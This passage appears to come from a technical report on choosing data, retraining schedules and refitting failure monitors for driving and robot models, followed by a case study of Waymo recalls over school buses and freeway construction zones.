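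Measuring harm in dollars lets the company compare delays with scraped bumpers, but it's a bad way to handle a condition that could kill someone. The company should restrict operation immediately when it finds such a condition, and use the score only to plan the repair.

### What to upload and label

A fleet records far more than anyone can store or label. *Physical AI* gives the example of drawer-opening robots that upload every case where a human operator took over and every pull with an unusual pattern of force, but only a sample of the routine successes.

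Active learning means choosing which inputs to label so as to learn more from each one. *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (2022), an early test for aerospace, uses a method that picks inputs the model is uncertain about and that differ from each other. Labelling half the inputs this way gave about the same performance as labelling all of them.

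Zhu and Yoon (2025), in *FrameScope*, tested frame selection on board a simulated car. They trained a small object detector on Waymo's public driving data, then updated it in six rounds on dashcam videos from another dataset. In each round, the software scored about 6,000 frames by how useful each was likely to be for training the detector, with extra weight for scenes that change quickly. It sent only the top 10% to a larger model for labelling, which cut the upload from 15.5 to 1.5 gigabytes per round.

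They compared this with three other ways of choosing the same number of frames. The table gives the average precision for detecting cars, where 1 is perfect, after three kinds of change in driving conditions.

| Selection method | Type of road | Time of day | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.476 | 0.472 | 0.506 |
| Most objects in the frame | 0.484 | 0.434 | 0.491 |
| Objects appearing or disappearing | 0.504 | 0.469 | 0.509 |
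| FrameScope | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.519 |

FrameScope was the best in every column, but labelling every frame in the time-of-day test would have given 0.552. Choosing crowded frames, one of the simpler rules, was worse than choosing at random when the time of day or the weather changed, probably because the number of cars in a picture is a poor guide to whether the light is unusual.

A larger model labeled the data in this experiment. This is cheap but risky for rare conditions such as construction closures, which the larger model may also mislabel. It makes sense to have people label the highest-priority groups and to use automatic labels for ordinary traffic.

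The number of separate events usually matters more than the number of frames. *Physical AI* describes a study of robots with handheld grippers in which new environments and objects kept improving performance, while more demonstrations in familiar environments stopped helping after a point. By the same reasoning, a team that can label 500 frames of construction closures should take ten from each of 50 closures rather than 500 from one.

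Pooling data across a fleet makes this easier. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots contributed to shared models for five manipulation tasks, and success rates generally rose with the number of robots. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety.

### Building examples of rare conditions

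Real examples of some conditions are too rare or dangerous to collect. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) created examples of one such condition, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. They reconstructed real street scenes in three dimensions, inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian, and calculated how a careful driver would respond. They used these examples to train driving models that convert camera images into a planned path.

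They sorted the scenarios into four difficulty levels by how soon the car would hit the pedestrian. After each round of training, they measured the failure rate $m(b)$ at each level $b$ and used it to set the level's share of the next batch:

$$q(b) = \frac{\max(m(b), \epsilon)}{\sum_{b'} \max(m(b'), \epsilon)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that no level drops out. With failure rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, a batch of 400 scenarios would contain 160, 120, 80 and 40 from the four levels.

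After five rounds, the share of test scenarios without a predicted collision rose from 26% to 58% for one model and from 39% to 77% for another. With the same training budget, the method had about 10% fewer collisions than the best alternative, so most of the improvement didn't depend on this particular way of dividing the batch. On a real car, the second model passed safely in one of five trials before training and four of five after, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

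The rule uses only the failure rate. If a level stays difficult because training doesn't help, it will keep getting the largest share of the data. The factor $r$ in the priority score guards against this, as long as engineers update it after each round.

### Bias in data that a monitor selects

A monitor can flag only cases that affect what it measures. Suppose a brightness check flags glare but not thin haze. If engineers retrain only on flagged cases, the model may improve in glare while its errors in haze continue. The alarm rate could then fall even though a large problem remains.

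Flagged trips can also distort estimates of how often errors occur. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 trips. Engineers label 500 of the flagged trips and find errors on 100 of them. They also label 500 random trips from the other 99,000 and find errors on five. Errors appear on 10.5% of the labelled trips, which is far higher than the error rate across the fleet.

To correct it, engineers can weight each labelled trip by the number of trips it represents. A labelled trip from the flagged set stands for 2 trips and one from the unflagged set for 198, so the estimated error rate is

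$$\frac{100 \times 2 + 5 \times 198}{100{,}000} \approx 1.2\%$$

About 83% of the estimated errors are on trips that raised no alarm. Weighting can't correct for a kind of trip that had no chance of being selected, so the labelled set must include some trips chosen at random.

It's less clear that engineers should use the same weights for training. Full weighting would make rare conditions rare again, defeating the purpose of collecting them. Sinha and colleagues describe a household robot that learns ten tasks by maximising its average performance. Training might make the robot better at loading dishwashers but worse at sweeping floors, and it would then serve a customer who mostly wants clean floors poorly. One compromise is to give rare groups extra weight in training, measure each group separately, and use the full weights only to estimate the fleet's overall error rate.

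A model trained mostly on hazardous scenes can also learn to expect hazards everywhere. Luo and colleagues paired each pedestrian scenario with a control that had the same scene and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. With the controls in the training data, the models braked unnecessarily in at most 1.3% of control scenes. Without them, the share of scenarios free of collisions rose to 94%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. For construction closures, the equivalent control would be the same street on a day when it's open.

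Another reason to keep ordinary driving data in the retraining set is that repeated retraining can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses skills it had already learned (*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, 2026). Zhu and Yoon used 70% new frames and 30% from earlier rounds. Luo and colleagues mixed their artificial scenes with real driving logs and rejected any version of the model whose error on the original task rose by more than 10%.

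Retraining a model to fix one problem can make the next problem harder to fix. When Luo and colleagues trained a model to stop at stop signs, it stopped before the line in 90% of tests. A copy that had already been trained to handle hidden pedestrians did so in only 60% after the same training. Teams that retrain a model for one group of alarms after another should check each new skill as well as the old ones.

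### When retraining is worth the cost

Choosing what to put in the next training set doesn't settle when to train. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat timing as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes. Over $T$ periods, the total is

$$C = eN\left(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

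where $N$ is the number of predictions per period, $e$ the cost of a mistake, $c$ the cost of retraining, $R$ the number of retrainings, and $p_t$ the error rate in period $t$ of the most recent model. The ratio $\alpha$ compares the price of retraining with the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a month, a mistake costs $10 and retraining costs $20,000, so $\alpha = 0.2$. The error rate is 5% in a model's first month and rises by three percentage points a month until the next retraining. Over eight months, the costs are:

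| Retrainings | Cost of mistakes | Cost of retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $124,000 | $0 | $124,000 |
| One, in month 5 | $76,000 | $20,000 | $96,000 |
| Two, in months 4 and 7 | $61,000 | $40,000 | $101,000 |
| Three, in months 3, 5 and 7 | $52,000 | $60,000 | $112,000 |

Retraining once is best here. If each retraining cost more than $48,000, keeping the old model for all eight months would be cheaper.

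Regol and colleagues also give an upper bound on the best number of retrainings, $R^*$:

$$R^* \leq T - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{L}}$$

Here $L$ is the largest difference in error rate, in any period, between a model and one trained a period later. The bound is based on the fact that an extra retraining can only help in the remaining periods, and by a limited amount in each. In the example $L = 0.03$, so the bound is 5.4, which rules out more than five retrainings. This is loose, since the best number is one. The bound is also slightly too strict when retraining is almost free, because the best schedule may then retrain in every period.

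Nobody knows $L$ in advance. Regol and colleagues estimated it from past data for an artificial dataset, and the bound using that estimate ruled out any retraining once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.96. Given perfect knowledge of the future, retraining stopped being worthwhile at an $\alpha$ of about 0.5.

Their own method uses a simple linear model to forecast the error rates of current and future models from a few past ones. At each step it compares pessimistic estimates (the 95th percentile) of the total cost of retraining and of keeping the current model. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets and came a close second on the other. The table compares it with the change detector ADWIN on electricity price data.

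| Method | Retrainings at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Cost at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Retrainings at $\alpha = 0.9$ | Cost at $\alpha = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Forecasting method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN triggered the same number of retrainings at both retraining costs, because cost is not an input to a test for change. The forecasting method adjusted to the cost, but it still retrained much less than it should have when the cost was low.

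### Fixed schedules and alarm-triggered retraining

A team could also ignore alarms and retrain on a fixed schedule. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared this with two automatic triggers in 3,933 runs. One trigger retrained the model when its recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other when ADWIN detected a change in the error rate. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took effect only after a delay.

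Most runs used artificial streams of 10,000 cases in which the correct answers began to follow a different rule halfway through. The change was abrupt, gradual, or recurring. In the recurring streams, the old and new rules alternated every 1,000 cases. The table gives the average accuracy after the change for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
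|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| Error threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| ADWIN | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| No retraining | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The fixed schedule was clearly better for abrupt and gradual changes. The triggers did slightly better with recurring changes, but that difference could be due to chance. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on two real datasets, about network intrusions and loan defaults.

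The error threshold failed mainly because it raised false alarms before the rule had changed. When new models took effect quickly, this policy used its whole retraining budget before the change. When they took effect after a long delay, its accuracy following an abrupt change rose from 49% to 72%, because it couldn't start another retraining while one was in progress. ADWIN, by contrast, often missed gradual changes and used only 30% of its budget on them.

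False alarms were an even bigger problem in card fraud data, where only 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent. In 51 of 54 trial settings, ADWIN used up the budget before a change was supposed to occur. Dasari saw this while screening datasets and left the fraud data out of the main comparison, so the result is more a warning about rare events than a measured ranking of the policies.

A fixed schedule can also waste retrainings. With 20 planned, one was due every 500 cases. At the longest delay in the main tests, 520 cases, each new model was not yet ready when the next retraining came due, so half of the planned retrainings never happened.

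For models that learned from every new case, none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference of practical importance. Learning from every new case may be hard to do in an aircraft or a car, where engineers need to test each new version before relying on it.

These results have important limits. Dasari used a simple linear classifier, and the correct answer arrived immediately after every prediction. A deep network may respond differently, and delayed answers would slow error-based triggers. The change also always came halfway through a stream of known length, so an evenly spaced schedule always had retrainings left after the change.

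Regol and colleagues, however, found that retraining on ADWIN's alarms had a slightly lower total cost than retraining at a regular interval chosen from past data on six of their seven datasets. They counted each retraining toward the total cost instead of limiting the number of retrainings, so false alarms couldn't use up a budget. A fixed schedule is therefore a sensible default when the number of retrainings is limited, but it isn't always the best policy.

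Neither study tested alarms that engineers had already grouped and diagnosed. Engineers can still use such alarms to choose data for the next training set, even if they retrain on a fixed schedule. If a finding is dangerous, the team can restrict the ODD immediately, so it doesn't have to rush the retraining.

### Testing the new model on the same alarm group

Before training, engineers should set aside some cases for testing from each alarm group they hope to fix. They should divide the cases by event or place, because frames from one construction closure look very similar. If there are closures at 40 sites, they could train on 30 and keep all the images from the other 10 for testing. In the fleet experiment with 96 robots, the researchers similarly tested the models on two robots that hadn't collected any training data.

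The old model should be tested on the same cases as the new one. Suppose the old model is wrong on 10 of 50 held-out closures and the new model is wrong on three, having fixed eight errors and introduced one. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of an improvement. It is weaker evidence of safety, because by the rule of three, even a perfect score on 50 independent closures would be consistent with an error rate of up to 6%.

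*Physical AI* recommends accepting a new model only if it does better than the frozen old one on held-out cases, both at the site where the failures occurred and elsewhere. For the construction example, engineers would need at least four sets of cases: new closures, the same streets when open, earlier alarm groups, and a random sample of ordinary trips. They should also decide in advance how much worse the new model may do on any set.

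Repeated testing gradually makes a test set less reliable, because engineers keep the models that happen to do well on it. Luo and colleagues used one set of 200 scenarios to choose between versions of their models and kept another 200, from different recordings, for the final result. *Physical AI* advises replacing the evaluation cases from time to time.

A repair can still fail in service, as robotaxi companies found with school buses and construction zones. Engineers should compare the group's error rate after release with the rate they predicted. If they expected retraining to cut errors at closures from 30 a month to 12, but there are still 25, retraining removed 17% of the errors instead of 60%. Another round of the same training should then get a lower priority.

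### Refitting the monitor

Retraining changes the network's internal features, so a box monitor or distance score fitted to the old model would compare the new model's features with outdated limits. Even a brightness check may need refitting, since its limits come from the old training images. If the new training set includes glare, the old limits would keep rejecting images that the new model can handle.

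*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with 434 recorded runs of robot arms controlled by four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A monitor scored how likely each run was to fail. The researchers calculated the monitor's AUROC by comparing failed runs with successful runs of the same task. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

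The monitor averaged 0.62 on the task used to fit it and 0.54 on another task, with a version of the model trained for that task. Changing the alarm threshold can't fix this drop because it doesn't change which runs have the highest scores. The task and the model changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the model alone.

Jadhav and colleagues then kept most of the monitor fixed and refitted its last layer after every run, based on whether the run had succeeded. This raised the average after the switch to 0.66. Starting again with only the new task's runs gave 0.61. The refitted monitor was no better than the frozen one during the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71 against 0.51. A team should therefore plan to supervise more closely just after a release, when the monitor is least reliable.

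Before any switch, the continuously refitted monitor performed worse than the frozen one, averaging 0.56 against 0.62. The tests also replayed recordings, so the monitor never stopped a robot. In service, when a monitor stops a run, engineers can't tell whether the run would have failed or the alarm was false. They can recover some of this information by letting the model continue the run in simulation, or by letting a random share of flagged runs finish where failure would do no harm.

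The threshold needs its own rule for when to adjust it. In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues adjusted it only after successful runs, since only those can produce a false alarm about failure. With this rule, the monitor raised false alarms on 8% of successful runs and caught 94% of failures by the end of the run. When they adjusted the threshold after every run, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures.

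Better models can also create new problems for an unchanged monitor. *Physical AI* (2026), a different survey with the same main title, points out that an improved robot may reach situations that its evaluation methods never covered. It recommends rechecking those methods against physical tests, even if they haven't changed.

Refitting the monitor also makes alarm rates hard to compare over time. If alarms fall from 5% of trips to 2% after a release, the environment may have become more familiar, or the new monitor may be less sensitive. Engineers can check by running both versions on the same 1,000 stored trips. If the old monitor flags 50 and the new one flags 20, the refit explains the whole fall. Once glare is in the training set, the new monitor may stop flagging it, so a team whose safety argument assumes glare is rare needs to keep counting it separately.

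## Robotaxi recalls over school buses and construction zones

Waymo, the robotaxi company whose cars stalled in the San Francisco blackout, has also had cars drive past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. In both cases, more incidents followed a software fix. The public record is good because a company that recalls a vehicle in the US must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, a dated account of the defect. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means that it updates their software or limits where they drive.

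Press reports give different vehicle counts, partly because there were several filings:

| Filing | Date | Subject | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 25E084 | 10 December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| Recall 26E026 | 6 May 2026 | Flooded higher-speed roads | 3,791 |
| Recall 26E035 | 17 June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| Query RQ26006 | 6 November 2026 | Whether the school-bus fix worked | 2,895 |
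| Recall 26E086 and a second recall | 19 November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes; police directing traffic | 4,488 each |

The first three counts come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA. The figure for the query comes from Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and the figure for the November recalls comes from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a press report that gave 3,871 for November, which is probably the June figure repeated. It's unclear why the query covers fewer cars than the recall it examines.

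### Why the cars drove past school buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars generally recognised these buses and stopped or began to stop, but some then set off too early. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on.

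School buses hadn't changed, so an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor that scored only the images would probably have flagged nothing. The failed assumption was that two parts of the software would work together. An engineer who treated every cluster of incidents as evidence about the environment would have looked for the cause there instead of in the software.

The problem came to light in several ways:

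- Company monitoring: Waymo's field monitoring identified an event on 22 September 2025, later judged to be the first of its kind. In October, its engineers analysed an increase in the rate at which cars passed school buses, and found the cause.
- The public: Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, reports that an Atlanta television station aired a video of one incident in September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and listed "Media Reports" as the prompt in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).
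- Police: Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November.
- School cameras: cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 incidents by late January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). The school district reported them to the police.

CBT News also dates the Atlanta incident to 22 September, but the recall report doesn't show whether this was the event Waymo's monitoring found.

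The record doesn't show how many of the other incidents Waymo detected by itself. The school cameras could help estimate this, because they didn't depend on Waymo's software. If, for example, Waymo had already logged 15 of the first 19 incidents that the Austin district documented, its detection rate would be about 79%, at least for buses with cameras in that city. Waymo could make this comparison, but outsiders would need its internal log.

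### Incidents after the school-bus fix

Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars approached a stopped school bus in Austin on a clear, dry morning. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop. It prompted a remote assistance agent to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

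In this failure, unlike the one in the recall, the car had good reason to ask for help, but the agent answered incorrectly. A better bus detector might have made the request unnecessary, but it wouldn't have corrected the agent's mistake.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the problem. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. It has not concluded that the fix failed, and the query will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, and that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

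Without the total, "majority" is hard to interpret. If there were 10 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, 75% would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate fell from 1.25 to 0.6. School holidays, a changing fleet and greater public attention would all affect the comparison. The later incidents show that the cars still passed stopped school buses after the update, whether because of the original defect or for other reasons.

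Opinions also differ on the right standard. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman judges Waymo's record to be far worse than human drivers', based on the data he could find. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers improperly pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include those rates.

### Construction closures on freeways

The freeway incidents began in Phoenix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. An internal safety committee began reviewing all six on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted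 freeway driving again the next day.

In the June recall that followed, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when a car might be in one. It also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

Incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three probably involved the three cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, which KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) dates to the same week. Another car appeared to try to pass highway police who were slowing traffic.

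California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating without a driver on the state's freeways, starting 11 November. The DMV called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that they came after the corrective actions for the May incidents. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo said nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that it was working with the state. By 17 November, Waymo had also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

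Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the software update for the second problem on 6 November.

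It is less clear how the freeway incidents were first discovered. The June report gives the dates of the committee's meetings but doesn't identify who or what first reported each event. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars described the experience to the press, and another driver filmed the car that tried to pass the police. Neither account shows whether a monitor had already raised an alarm.

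### Detection and response can fail separately

A robotaxi can handle one kind of construction zone or school bus encounter and fail on another. For example, a closure may begin with a sign on a ramp or a row of cones beside an open lane. A register of assumptions that lists only "the car handles construction zones" would be too broad to test.

The incidents also differ in whether the car detected the condition:

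| Incident | Did the car detect the condition? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | The car set off to avoid blocking the bus |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Partly: it stopped and asked | The remote agent gave the wrong answer |
| Phoenix closures, April 2026 | No | The car did not recognise the closure signs |
| Flooded road, 20 April 2026 | Yes | The car slowed but did not stop |
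| Bay Area closures, May 2026 | Unclear | The car gave priority to other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both |

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor that relied on the car's own recognition of construction signs would not have flagged the Phoenix cars. Those closures were planned, so a list of them from the road authority could have provided an independent check. In the school bus and flood cases, the cars had detected the condition, so the log would also need to include their decisions.

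### Testing the repair where it failed

Waymo said it had validated the school-bus fix before installing it, but the recall report doesn't describe the tests. A school official later described a four-hour session in a parking lot, where Waymo tested two cars with seven school buses of different makes. Two or three more violations followed.

A parking lot is a reasonable place to check whether a car recognises different buses, but it poorly reproduces a busy street where other drivers pass the bus and a remote agent has to answer quickly. A realistic test of the January incident would have had to include the agent.

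Showing that new software is better also takes many encounters. Suppose cars with the old software drove past one in every 200 stopped school buses. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 600 independent encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that the new software's rate was lower, and about 6,000 to show a tenfold improvement.

### Restricting operation before the repair is ready

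Restrictions on where the cars could drive generally came much sooner than software fixes:

| Problem | Starting event | Restriction | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None around schools | 5–17 November |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development on 6 May |
| Construction zones | 18 May 2026 | Next day | 16–29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes | 9 November 2026 | 11 November in California, elsewhere by 17 November | Still in development on 30 November |

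For flooding, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude higher-risk places and times, as it explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall reports describe the later fixes only as software changes, so they don't show whether Waymo retrained a model. Either way, engineers had to develop, test and install the changes, while a restriction needed less new software.

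For school buses, by contrast, Waymo declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Given the later incidents, a pause at pick-up and drop-off times would have been a sensible precaution while the company collected evidence that the fix worked.

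Waymo eased its freeway restrictions after the April incidents and again in June, and more cars entered closures each time. California will lift its ban only when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. This condition is better than a fixed date, provided that the tests include the kinds of closure where the cars failed.

### What companies have to report

In the US, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo said the child had minor injuries.

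Other crashes go into monthly reports. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a five-day report from May, includes the weather, the type of road and whether the car was within its ODD. The ODD entry could help a regulator find conditions missing from the ODD, but the company supplies only a yes-or-no answer.

Crash reports also miss many of the events described here. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or the closed-lane events in the autumn. NHTSA learned of the school-bus problem from the media and received the recall report only after Waymo had decided that a recall was necessary. As an additional control, California's DMV approves the written ODD and can restrict operation later. It approved an expanded ODD for Waymo on 21 November 2025, as the company notes in *Advice Letter 0004*.

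UN and EU rules put more emphasis on monitoring by the manufacturer. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after vehicles enter service and report critical ones to the approval authority. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, also includes in-service reporting. Reports under any of these systems would reveal more about a company's monitors if they stated how the company first learned of each event. A regulator could then count the events the company found before the police, a school or a passenger reported them.
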